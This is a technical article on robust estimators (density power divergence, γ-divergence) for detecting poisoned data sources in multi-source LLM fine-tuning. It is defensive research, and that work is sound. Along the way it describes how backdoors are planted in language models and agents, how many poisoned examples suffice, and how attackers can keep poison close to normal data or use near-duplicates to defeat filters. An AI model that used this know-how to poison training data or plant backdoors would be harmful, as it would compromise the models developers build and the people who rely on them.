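# Robust estimators for detecting poisoned data sources in multi-source model training

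## Poisoned sources in pooled training data

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay close to the truth when some of the data is bad. The field dates from the 1960s, and its founders worried more about faulty measurements and wrong assumptions than about deliberate attacks. It nevertheless seems well suited to a problem that developers of language models now have. They train on data from many contributors, any of whom may have planted harmful examples, and they want to identify those who did. One tool they could use is the minimum density power divergence estimator, a variant of maximum likelihood that gives less weight to improbable examples. Whether such an estimator can identify a malicious contributor depends heavily on what that contributor wants and how much of the data they control, and also on what counts as identifying them.

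### Where fine-tuning data comes from

Fine-tuning trains a model that has already learned from a huge body of text on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an instruction with a response, and training makes responses of that kind more probable. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) points out that these sets often contain only thousands of examples but are still expensive to write by hand.

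Developers get training data from other people. A laboratory may buy instructions from several vendors, license specialist text from partners and accept datasets from independent contributors, as in the setting of *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026). Developers also use data from public repositories, an arrangement that *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoning attacks, describes as an unverified supply chain. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds crowdsourcing and notes how hard it is to vet the contributions. Some chat users submit finished conversations, so they write both the instruction and the response. Others talk to a hosted chatbot whose provider keeps the logs, and they control only their own prompts. In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals keep their data and send model updates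 to a central server, which combines them.

A source is a contributor whose examples the developer can tell apart from the rest by origin, and the pooled data is the merged training set. The developer has to choose how finely to divide the sources. For example, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) profiles Mercor, a data company that recruits contractors to produce training data and whose clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A laboratory may treat Mercor as a single source, even though Mercor itself can treat each contractor as a separate one.

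Whether data is tagged by worker or only by vendor matters when a single worker misbehaves. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes chose the worst answer to sabotage training, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people also rate answers. Worker tags would identify this contractor as a bad source, while vendor tags would mix their ratings into a mostly honest one. Cox also found contractors who were fired for submitting AI-written work, so a source can be bad without intending to harm the model. An honest vendor can also become a bad source if intruders get in. An attack in March 2026 exposed about four terabytes of Mercor's data. This was theft, not poisoning, but an intruder who can copy a vendor's files may also be able to edit them.

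### What the adversary wants

Poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an adversary wants. The adversary here can only supply data. As in the threat model of *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), they cannot change the base model's weights, the training algorithm or the order of the examples.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. An availability attack damages the model's overall performance. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that asks website owners to hide links to buggy code in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. A targeted attack causes errors only on a few inputs the attacker chooses. In one documented case, attackers submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family to a virus-sharing service so that the classifier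 would misclassify that family.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built one by fine-tuning a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed them. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents, models that write and run software, to execute an attacker's code. Ordinary accuracy tests reveal general damage from poisoning, but they miss a backdoor unless the test inputs contain the trigger.

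Backdoors also require few poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every model produce gibberish in response to a trigger, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. One hundred documents were not enough. In their fine-tuning experiments, too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

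*SilentCall* (2026) ran a similar test on an agent with a hidden tool-call backdoor, in 161 fine-tuning runs of a small open model. A run counted as a success if the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour, reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where 750 was nearly half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The threshold depends on the behaviour and the model, so neither 250 nor 750 can be assumed to hold in a new setting. More clean data did not dilute the attack away in either experiment, and it may even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found poisoned examples that could fail to install a backdoor by themselves but installed it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format.

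It is less clear how often any of this happens outside experiments. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, and the cases it lists (the virus-sharing service, Gmail's spam filter, Microsoft's Tay chatbot) all involved systems that kept learning from what people sent them. Souly and colleagues think adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but say that how feasible this is in practice is less well studied.

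### Bad examples or bad sources

Robust statistics usually measures corruption as a fraction of individual examples. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) describe this model as a game in *Robust Statistics*. Someone draws clean examples from an unknown distribution. An adversary sees them all, knows which algorithm the statistician plans to run, and replaces a fraction ε of them with any examples it chooses. The statistician gets only the altered set. In weaker versions, the adversary must decide about each example separately, or can only mix in draws from some bad distribution.

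In every version, ε must stay below one half. Suppose the true distribution is either A or B. An adversary who controls half the examples can turn data from either one into the same even mixture of A and B, so no algorithm can tell which is the true distribution.

The other model counts contributors. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, consider N sources of m examples each, and let the adversary corrupt a fraction α of the sources. A corrupt source may change all of its examples or only a few. If it poisons a share q of them, then

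ε = αq

and ε is at most α. Going from ε back to α is not possible. Take 20 sources of 500 examples, 10,000 in all, and let ε be 5%, which is 500 bad examples. They may all sit in one source, so that α is 5% as well. Or there may be 25 in every source, in which case α is 100% and no honest source is left to compare the others with.

Konstantinov and colleagues prove that a learner can approach the best available model if it keeps the data sources separate and fewer than half are corrupt. Robust training on merged data carries no such guarantee, so a developer who merges the sources without recording their origins loses this protection. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) gives a more practical reason to keep sources separate. If a robust rule combines them, security depends on the fraction of bad sources, not on how much bad data they send, so a contributor gains nothing by uploading a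 million examples instead of a thousand.

Adversaries also differ in when they choose which sources to corrupt. Konstantinov and colleagues call an adversary fixed-set if the choice does not depend on the data, as when hackers have broken into two particular vendors or someone has bribed an annotator. A flexible-set adversary first inspects all the data and then picks which sources to corrupt, up to some limit. This requires a view of the whole pool, which suggests an insider at the laboratory. The flexible-set adversary is strictly stronger, because discarding a well-chosen honest source already biases the remaining data.

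These models are an awkward fit for backdoors. Guarantees in robust statistics typically ensure that an estimate changes little when ε, the corrupted fraction of the data, is small. That is enough for estimating an average, but a few hundred examples can implant a backdoor however small ε is.

### Three goals that come apart

Defending against poisoned data can mean training a good model despite the poison, flagging the bad examples, or identifying the bad source. These goals roughly match NIST's categories of robust training, data sanitization, and poison forensics, which traces an attack noticed after deployment back to the training examples behind it. It is easy to mistake success at one of these goals for success at another.

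Suppose ten sources send five numbers each, and the model is an estimate of their centre. Nine honest sources each send −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, while the tenth sends 2 five times. The median of all fifty numbers is still 0, so the poisoning doesn't change the model if it uses the median. The five bad examples can't be flagged individually because they are identical to the nine honest 2s. Comparing the sources makes the tenth easy to identify, since it is the only one that sends nothing but 2s.

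Now suppose all ten sources are honest, but five of them copied from a public website where an adversary had planted a 50, so each of the five supplies a 50 instead of a 0. Any filter will find the five 50s, and the remaining numbers average 0. But the origin tags lead to five innocent vendors, not to the adversary.

Identifying the poisoned source does not guarantee a clean model either. If a vendor sends 5,000 poisoned examples and a filter removes 4,000 of them, the removed examples leave little doubt that the vendor is responsible. But the remaining 1,000 are about as many as the backdoor in *SilentCall* needed, so the model may well be poisoned unless the developer drops that vendor's whole delivery.

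Narang and colleagues fine-tune a separate model on each source, generate new training responses from what those models agree on, and train a fresh model on the result. In their experiments, this suppressed unwanted behaviour while keeping the useful skill the sources shared. By design, the method doesn't identify the bad examples or the source they came from. That's fine for someone who only wants a safe model, but a laboratory deciding whether to renew a vendor's contract needs to know which source was poisoned.

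### Outliers, means and medians

An outlier is an example far from the bulk of the data or, more precisely, one that is very improbable under a model that fits the bulk. Using outliers to find poison requires the assumption, stated by NIST, that poisoned samples are "typically different than regular training samples". How well robust estimators work as detectors depends almost entirely on whether that is true.

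An outlier filter can flag honest data that is unusual, such as the work of the only contributor who writes about maritime law, and it can miss poison that looks ordinary. In Furukawa and Oprea's attack, the attacker contributed plain requests for a question on some topic, each answered with a suitable question. The best filter they tried reached an F1 score of 0.378, where F1 combines the share of poison caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Their attack aimed to leak other users' data, not to plant a backdoor, but it suggests how little may distinguish poison from honest data.

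The reason to care about outliers at all is that standard training is so sensitive to them. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter value under which the observed data is most probable. In practice one minimises the sum of −log f(x), where f(x) is the probability or density that the model gives to example x. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning does this with the probabilities of the responses. For a normal distribution with unknown centre μ and standard deviation 1,

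−log f(x) = (x − μ)²/2 + constant

so the best μ is the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the mean. Each example pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance, and the pull has no upper limit.

The mean and the median of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 are both 0. Changing the 1 to 10 raises the mean to 1.8, above all four of the unchanged numbers, and changing it to 1,000 raises the mean to 199.8. The median stays at 0 in both cases, and an adversary would have to control three of the five numbers to move it arbitrarily far. But the median is less precise on clean normal data, where it needs about 57% more examples to do as well as the mean. There is also no obvious median for a model with billions of parameters, which is part of the appeal of estimators that keep the likelihood and change only how much each example counts.

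### An example with twenty sources

The 20 sources of 500 examples each can serve as a test case. Suppose a scoring procedure gives each example one number, such as a measure of how surprising the response is, scaled so that clean examples follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Nineteen sources are honest and one is corrupt, so α is 5% and ε is at most 5%.

Even with no poison, about 27 of the 10,000 numbers would be above 3 or below -3. Roughly three quarters of the sources would contain at least one of these by chance, so a developer who treats every such example as evidence of poisoning will suspect most of the honest contributors. Source averages vary much less, since the average of 500 clean numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.045.

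If the corrupt source places all 500 of its examples at 10, the pooled mean rises to about 0.5 and the pooled median to only about 0.07. If it places just 50 examples at 10 and leaves the others clean, the corrupted fraction ε falls to 0.5% and the mean rises by 0.05. Placing all 500 at 1 raises the mean by the same amount, but no single example looks unusual, because about one in six honest examples is higher than 1.

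A flexible-set adversary can do slightly better by choosing which source to corrupt. The lowest of 20 honest source averages is typically around −0.08, and removing that source raises the overall average by about 0.004 before the adversary adds any poisoned examples. The gain would be larger with fewer or more varied sources.

The twenty-source example assumes, as Konstantinov and colleagues do, that all clean data comes from one distribution. *The poison of dimensionality* notes that in most applications, and especially in language models, different sources may follow different distributions. An honest vendor of medical text could therefore stand out as much as a saboteur. This makes the example easier than real use, so a method that cannot find the corrupt source here is unlikely to find one among real vendors.

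## How the minimum density power divergence estimator works

*Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence* (Basu, Harris and colleagues, 1998) introduced the minimum density power divergence estimator. A single number, β, controls how strongly the estimator discounts improbable examples. At β = 0 it is maximum likelihood, and larger values discount these examples more heavily. The discount for each example is determined during fitting, so nobody has to decide beforehand which examples are outliers.

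### The divergence

Let g be the probability density of the data and f the density under a model. A divergence measures the gap between them, and is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. For β above 0, the density power divergence is

∫ [ f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)·g·f^β + (1/β)·g^(1+β) ] dx

The divergence is never negative because the bracket is never negative at any point x. With x fixed, the bracket's derivative with respect to f is (1+β)·f^(β−1)·(f − g), which is negative when f is below g and positive when f is above it. The bracket is therefore smallest at f = g, where its terms cancel to zero.

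At β = 1 the bracket is (f − g)², so the divergence is the squared distance between the two densities. As β approaches 0 it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ g·log(g/f) dx, and minimising that is maximum likelihood. The logarithm makes maximum likelihood fragile. Where the data contains a few examples but the model has almost no density, log(g/f) is enormous, so a fit that ignores a distant outlier incurs an almost unlimited penalty. A positive β puts an upper bound on this penalty.

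Of course, nobody knows g. A statistician has n examples drawn from it, and many robust methods require turning those examples into a smooth curve before fitting anything. The Hellinger distance, for instance, involves the square root of g, which makes no sense for a set of isolated points. Smoothing adds a choice of how much to smooth, and it works badly in many dimensions. Basu, Mandal and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Composite Hypothesis based on the Density Power Divergence*, explain why the density power divergence avoids all this. The term f^(1+β) involves only the model. The term in g^(1+β) involves only the data, so it is the same for every candidate model and one can drop it. That leaves g·f^β, whose integral is the average value of f^β over the data distribution, and the average over the actual examples estimates it directly. The minimum density power divergence estimator (MDPDE)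 is the parameter value that minimises

∫ f^(1+β) dx − (1 + 1/β)·(1/n)·Σ f(xᵢ)^β

The sum rewards a model for giving the examples high density. The integral grows when the density is concentrated in a narrow peak, which normally prevents the fitted model from putting all its probability on a few examples.

### From the divergence to weights

At the minimum, the derivative of this expression with respect to the parameter is zero. Write u(x) for the score, the derivative of log f(x), which measures how hard example x pulls on the parameter. The derivative of f^β is β·f^β·u, and the derivative of f^(1+β) is (1+β)·f^(1+β)·u. Dividing through by 1+β gives the estimating equation:

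(1/n)·Σ f(xᵢ)^β·u(xᵢ) = ∫ f^(1+β)·u dx

Maximum likelihood sets the sum of the scores to zero. This estimator first multiplies each score by the example's weight, f^β. The right-hand side is the average value the left-hand side would have if the data came from the model. Without it, the estimator would be wrong even on clean data. For example, an estimate of a standard deviation would be too small, because the weights shrink the contribution of the tails.

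The simplest case is a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ. The score is (x − μ)/σ², and by symmetry the right-hand side is zero. The constant in front of the normal density cancels too, so one can scale the weights to be 1 at the centre. What remains is a weighted mean:

μ = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−β·(xᵢ − μ)²/2σ²)

| Distance from μ | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | Weight at β = 1 |
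|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 3σ | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 4σ | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 8σ | 0.04 | 0.0000001 | about 10^−14 |

Honest examples also lose weight. At β = 0.5, an ordinary example at 1σ loses about a fifth of its weight. At β = 0.1, an example at 4σ keeps nearly half its weight, even though only about one in 16,000 draws would be that extreme by chance.

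In the twenty-source example, the corrupt source moved the pooled mean by about 0.5 by placing all its examples at 10. At β = 0.5, each of those examples has a weight of about 10^−11, so they don't measurably move the estimate.

### Computing the estimate

The weights and μ depend on each other, so we compute them alternately. *Robust Analysis for Resilient AI System* (Wang, Jin and Kang, 2025) gives an algorithm of this kind for linear regression. It starts from an ordinary least-squares fit and computes each example's weight from its residual, the gap between the observed and the fitted value. It then refits by weighted least squares, and repeats the weighting and refitting until the estimates barely change.

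For the numbers −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 10, with σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the calculation starts from the ordinary mean, 1.8.

| Example | Weight in step 1 (μ = 1.8) | Weight in step 2 (μ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00000005 | 0.00000000002 |
| New μ | 0.04 | −0.21 |

The first step also downweights −1, because the outlier has pulled the starting point away from it. The −1 regains its weight once μ has moved back. A third step gives −0.24, and the procedure converges to −0.25, the mean of the four numbers other than 10.

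However, the result depends on the starting point. If the procedure starts at 10, the value 10 has a weight of 1 and all the others have weights below a billionth, so the estimate stays at 10. The objective has a second, shallower minimum there. A convex loss could not have this second minimum, so the loss is not convex in general, although Wang and colleagues describe theirs as convex. It is safer to start from the median, or to try several starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective.

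Wang and colleagues recompute σ from the unweighted residuals, so outliers inflate it and regain weight. For the five numbers, this gives an initial σ of about 4.1, which raises the weight of the 10 in the first step from 0.00000005 to 0.37. One can instead use a robust measure of spread, or estimate σ and μ together by minimising the divergence over both.

### How far a few examples can move the estimate

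The influence function measures how far the estimate moves, per unit of contamination, when a tiny share of the data sits at one point. Suppose a share ε of the examples sits at a distance x from the true mean and the rest are clean. The contaminated examples pull the estimate towards them with total force ε·x·exp(−βx²/2σ²). Once the estimate has moved by a small amount δ, the clean examples pull it back with force δ·(1+β)^(−3/2), a factor that comes from averaging over the normal distribution. The estimate rests where the two forces balance, and δ/ε is the influence:

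(1+β)^(3/2)·x·exp(−βx²/2σ²)

At β = 0 the influence is x, so the influence on the ordinary mean has no limit. For any positive β the influence is bounded, and it reaches its maximum at x = σ/√β. At β = 0.5 that is 1.41σ from the centre, and the influence there is 1.58σ, so 1% of bad data can move the estimate by about 0.016σ at most.

The MDPDE is also redescending, meaning that an example's influence falls back towards zero beyond that maximum. The influence is 0.58σ for examples at 3σ, 0.13σ at 4σ and practically zero at 8σ. The median has bounded influence but is not redescending. A distant outlier moves it as much as a nearby one on the same side, which is why the corrupt source in the twenty-source case still shifted the median slightly.

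The maximum influence is lowest at exactly β = 0.5, where it is 1.58σ, compared with 2.21σ at β = 0.1 and 1.72σ at β = 1, so a larger β is not always safer. At β = 0.5, examples within about 1.56σ of the centre influence the estimate more than they would influence the ordinary mean, which helps an attacker who can keep poison close to normal data.

### The price on clean data

If there is no contamination, discounting examples wastes information. Basu, Mandal and colleagues give the general formula for the variance of the MDPDE in large samples. For the normal mean, it reduces to the variance of the ordinary mean multiplied by (1+β)³/(1+2β)^(3/2). The inverse of that factor is the estimator's efficiency relative to the ordinary mean, which is about 99% at β = 0.1 and 84% at β = 0.5. At β = 1 it is about 65%, roughly the same as the median's.

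An estimator with 84% efficiency needs 19% more examples to reach the same precision as a fully efficient one. With 10,000 examples and σ = 1, its standard error is 0.011 instead of 0.010. This increase is much smaller than the error of 0.5 that the estimator avoids.

It is not always so cheap. For the mean of a normal distribution in p dimensions, with independent coordinates of equal spread, the same calculation gives an efficiency of

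[(1+2β)/(1+β)²]^((p+2)/2)

In 100 dimensions this is about 66% at β = 0.1 and about 0.25% at β = 0.5. In many dimensions nearly every honest example is far from the centre, and small differences in distance produce huge differences in weight, so a few honest examples determine the estimate. A value of β that works well when each example is a single number can therefore be useless when each example is a long vector.

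### Choosing β

No single value of β is right for every problem. Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, note that the 1998 paper found the efficiency unacceptably low above β = 1, so people generally choose a value between 0 and 1. Within that range, one can choose β by deciding how much efficiency to give up. For the normal mean, accepting a 5% loss gives β ≈ 0.22.

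Another option is to choose β from the data. For each candidate β, one estimates the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, and picks the β with the lowest estimate. The bias is hard to estimate because it depends on the true parameter, which is unknown. In practice one substitutes a pilot estimate that is known to be very robust, such as the MDPDE with a large β, so the chosen β depends on the pilot.

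Cross-validation scores each setting by its predictions on held-out examples, but those examples contain poison too, so a model that fits the poison can score well. Wang and colleagues use cross-validation to set another parameter of their method, a penalty on the regression coefficients. They sort the examples by residual and distribute them so that each held-out part has a similar share of outliers. This makes the parts comparable, but the outliers still count toward the score.

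All of these criteria aim for a good estimate of the parameter, but the β that gives the best estimate may not give the fewest false positives for someone using the weights to find poison. A larger β separates distant examples from the bulk more sharply, but it also gives less weight to honest examples that are merely unusual.

### Examples that are not identically distributed

So far every clean example has come from the same distribution. Fine-tuning data isn't like that, because the right response depends on the prompt. Regression has the same structure in a simpler form, with an output y whose distribution depends on an input. Jana, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic breakdown point analysis of the minimum density power divergence estimator*, study the version of the MDPDE for independent examples that are not identically distributed. Example i has its own density fᵢ, but all the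 densities share one parameter. One minimises the average of the individual objectives:

(1/n)·Σ [ ∫ fᵢ^(1+β) dy − (1 + 1/β)·fᵢ(yᵢ)^β ]

In linear regression with normal errors, the weight is exp(−βr²/2σ²), where r is the residual. An output of 50 can therefore get a high weight for one input and a weight near zero for another, depending on how probable it is given the input.

The weight depends only on the residual, so an example with an extreme input keeps its full weight as long as the fitted line passes close to it. Such an example can change the slope a lot, because the score multiplies the residual by the input. The influence of a bad output is bounded for any fixed input, but an adversary who supplies training data chooses both the inputs and the outputs, and the influence is unbounded if the inputs can be any size.

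### Breakdown

The influence function describes how an estimator responds when a tiny share of the data is contaminated. In *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out that it is a poor guide to larger shares, since estimators with identical influence functions can differ strikingly in robustness. The usual measure for larger shares is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of bad data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. An estimate of a standard deviation can break down by exploding to infinity or imploding to zero.

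Maximum likelihood has a breakdown point of zero in most models. The MDPDE of a normal mean with σ fixed has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible. If σ must also be estimated, Jana and colleagues report the 1998 result that the breakdown point is β/(1+β)^(3/2), which is about 9% at β = 0.1 and 27% at β = 0.5.

To see where that formula comes from, suppose a share ε of the examples are exact copies of one another. Centre the model on the copies and let σ shrink towards zero. The integral in the objective and the copies' part of the sum both grow without limit, in the ratio of (1+β)^(−1/2) to (1 + 1/β)·ε. When ε exceeds β/(1+β)^(3/2), the copies' part is larger than the integral, so the objective falls without limit and the best fit is an infinitely narrow spike on the copies. An attacker who submits many near-duplicates could therefore capture the fit, more easily at a small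 β than at a moderate one.

For regression, Jana and colleagues (2025) prove that the breakdown point is at least β/(1+β). The main condition is that the contaminating distributions are no more concentrated than the model's own as the estimate breaks down. The bound is 9% at β = 0.1, 33% at β = 0.5 and 50% at β = 1. With normal errors, it rises to 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1, provided that the contamination moves off to infinity and spreads out without limit. The result covers only explosion of σ, so it does not cover spikes on copies. For Poisson regression, which models counts, their numerical bound is at least 20% for every β in the same range.

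In their numerical experiments, the estimate sometimes broke down well below the bound of one half. In one experiment, the clean data followed the line 35 + x, and the contamination followed 50 + 2x with a smaller spread, so the contamination stayed at a fixed place instead of receding to infinity. The estimate broke down at about 13% contamination for β = 0.05, 24% for β = 0.1, and 45% for β of 0.25 or more. A moderate β did well here, but the theorem's bound of one half for any positive β clearly doesn't apply to an adversary who stays at a finite distance. The proofs also don't cover logistic regression, because a key condition can fail when the outcomes come from a fixed, bounded set. The same problem applies to a language model, which chooses from a fixed vocabulary.

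Roy, Ghosh and colleagues emphasise that their lower bounds on the breakdown point, for identically distributed data, often do not depend on the dimension. This is an advantage over a large class of older robust estimators, the affine-equivariant M-estimators, whose breakdown point is at most 1/(p+1) in p dimensions, or about 1% in 100 dimensions. The loss of efficiency remains, however, so at a fixed β an estimate in many dimensions can be safe from breakdown and still be too noisy to use.

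Even where the proofs apply, a breakdown point guarantees only that the error is bounded. The error can still be large, and an adversary may still be able to choose it. In the earlier example of a normal mean with σ known and β = 0.5, the breakdown point is one half. If 30% of the examples lie 2σ above the true mean, the estimate moves by 0.73σ, while the ordinary mean, whose breakdown point is zero, moves by only 0.6σ. Someone planting a backdoor wants a particular finite change in the model, so being unable to push the parameters to infinity doesn't stop them.

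### The γ-divergence and heavy contamination

The density power divergence has another weakness when a large share of the data is bad. Outliers so distant that their weights are practically zero still count in n, so the left-hand side of the estimating equation shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε while the right-hand side stays the same. This doesn't affect the estimate of a normal mean, because the right-hand side is zero, but it inflates the estimate of a standard deviation. If the true σ is 1 and the mean is known, the MDPDE with β = 0.5 estimates σ at about 1.16 when 30% of the examples are very distant outliers, and at about 1.02 when 5% are.

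Fujisawa and Eguchi (2008), in *Robust parameter estimation with a small bias against heavy contamination*, use a related measure, the γ-divergence, to remove this error. Its tuning parameter γ plays the same role as β. The estimate minimises

(1/(1+γ))·log ∫ f^(1+γ) dx − (1/γ)·log[ (1/n)·Σ f(xᵢ)^γ ]

Because of the logarithms, the estimating equation now contains ratios:

Σ f(xᵢ)^γ·u(xᵢ) / Σ f(xᵢ)^γ = ∫ f^(1+γ)·u dx / ∫ f^(1+γ) dx

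The factor 1 − ε appears in both the numerator and the denominator on the left, so it cancels. In the example above, the γ-divergence recovers σ = 1 exactly, whether 5% or 30% of the data are outliers. For the normal mean with σ known, the two methods give the same estimate.

Fujisawa (2019), in *Robust Statistics via Gamma-Divergence*, says that earlier theory relied on substitutes such as the influence function because latent bias, the error caused by outliers, was hard to study directly. He considers the problem of keeping this bias small under heavy contamination solved, after more than 25 years. That is fair when the outliers lie where the model's density is close to zero. Nakagawa and Hashimoto, in *Comparison of two robust Bayes estimations using the divergence under heavy contamination*, explain that the 2008 result depends on this assumption, although it makes none about the share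 of outliers. An adversary who places poison among normal examples violates the assumption, and the cancellation no longer works.

The γ-divergence is not always the better choice. Roy, Basu and colleagues consider a very broad class of divergences and look for the estimator with the lowest worst-case variance at a required breakdown point. The best divergence always belongs to a family with an extra parameter φ, where φ = 1 gives the density power divergence and φ close to 0 gives the γ-divergence. The best φ depends on the required breakdown point and the exponent in the weights, but not on the model or the kind of contamination, and it can differ from both of these values. This result gives a way to choose φ once the exponent is fixed, but not a way to choose the exponent.

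Regression adds a complication because the share of outliers may vary with the input. *On Difference Between Two Types of γ-divergence for Regression* (2018) compares two ways of extending the γ-divergence to regression and proves that only one stays strongly robust in general when the share varies. Backdoor data is an extreme case. If the trigger never occurs in honest data, every example that contains it is poisoned, and no honest example shows the right response to it.

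For detection, the most useful idea in this literature may be to estimate the share of outliers along with the parameter. Kanamori and Fujisawa (2013), in *Robust Estimation under Heavy Contamination using Enlarged Models*, do so by enlarging the model, and use the estimated share to pick out the outliers. With the density power divergence, one can replace f by c·f, where c is the share of clean data, and minimise over c as well. The result is

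c = [ (1/n)·Σ f(xᵢ)^β ] / ∫ f^(1+β) dx

which is the average weight in the data divided by the average weight that clean data would have. Substituting this c back into the objective turns the fit into a γ-divergence fit with γ = β, so the γ-divergence amounts to the density power divergence with an allowance for missing clean data.

In the twenty-source example at β = 0.5, clean examples have an average weight of 0.816. When 500 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned and placed at 10, the average over the pool falls to about 0.776 and c is 95%, which is correct. When the 500 poisoned examples are at 1, c is above 99%, and nearly all of them count as clean.

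## Using the estimator to train neural networks and language models

Training a neural network means lowering a loss step by step, usually on small random batches of examples. Training with the density power divergence replaces the usual loss with a new one and leaves the rest of the procedure almost unchanged. Researchers have tried this on small regression networks, image classifiers and, in one substantial case, language models that learn from human preferences. No published experiment appears to have used the new loss to find a poisoned source in a language model's fine-tuning data.

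### The loss for a classifier

A classifier gives each of J possible labels a probability p_k. The integral over outputs then becomes a sum over labels, and the loss for an example with label y is

Σ p_k^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)·p_y^β

Since the derivative of p is p times the derivative of log p, the gradient is

(1+β)·[ Σ p_k^(1+β)·∇log p_k − p_y^β·∇log p_y ]

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, and minimizing it is maximum likelihood estimation for labels. The new loss multiplies its gradient, −∇log p_y, by the example's weight, p_y^β, so improbable labels have less influence on the fit. The sum over k is the usual correction that keeps the fitted probabilities right on clean data.

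With two labels, one can work out how strongly a single example pushes up the log-odds of its own label.

| Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Under cross-entropy, the least probable labels have the most influence on training. At β = 0.5, a label's influence peaks at a probability of about 0.27 and shrinks towards zero as the label becomes less probable.

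Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy, from 2018, is closely related to the density power divergence. Its loss, (1 − p_y^q)/q, gives the same weights when q = β but has no sum over labels to correct for them, so the fitted probabilities are too extreme. If 70% of identical inputs have label A and 30% have label B, both methods choose A, but the best fit under generalised cross-entropy with q = 0.5 gives it a probability of 84%, whereas the density power divergence gives 70%.

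### Regression networks

Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, apply the estimator to networks that predict a number. They call the method rRNet. With normal errors of standard deviation σ and residuals rᵢ, the loss is, up to a constant,

(σ√(2π))^(−β)·[ 1/√(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)·(1/n)·Σ exp(−βrᵢ²/2σ²) ]

The algorithm starts from random network parameters and a robust estimate of σ, based on the median absolute deviation of the initial residuals. It holds σ fixed and trains the network for 100 passes over the data with Adam, a standard gradient method. Then it holds the network fixed and finds the best σ. It repeats both steps until the loss stops falling. Ghosh and Jana prove that this converges to stationary points if each network update lowers the loss by enough, although a stationary point need not be the best fit. They also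 keep σ above a small floor so that the fit cannot collapse onto a batch of duplicates.

As in linear regression, a bad output has bounded influence for any given input. A single bound covers all inputs only if the network's gradients are bounded, and in common architectures the gradients can grow with the input.

The breakdown point is 50% for 0 < β ≤ 1, compared with zero for least squares. This theorem assumes that the clean data follows the model and that the logarithm of the error density is strictly concave, as it is for normal errors. Like the linear regression result, it assumes that the bad outputs move off to infinity, so it doesn't cover an adversary who keeps them at a moderate distance.

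In one simulation, a network with five hidden layers learned a wavy curve from 800 points with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The corrupted points had errors centred on 2, about 20 standard deviations from zero. The table gives the mean squared error on clean test data, averaged over 1,000 simulated datasets.

| Training loss | No corruption | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.013 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.410 |
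| β = 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.116 | 0.315 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| β = 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Tukey's loss | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.018 |

At β = 0.1, the fit is already poor with 20% corruption. The theoretical breakdown point is 50%, but this guarantees only that the error stays bounded. At β = 0.3, the error barely changes. Tukey's loss, a much older redescending method, does nearly as well. In another simulation, Ghosh and Jana replaced both the inputs and the outputs of the corrupted points. With 30% corruption, the test error was 0.008 at β = 0.3 and 0.230 for least squares.

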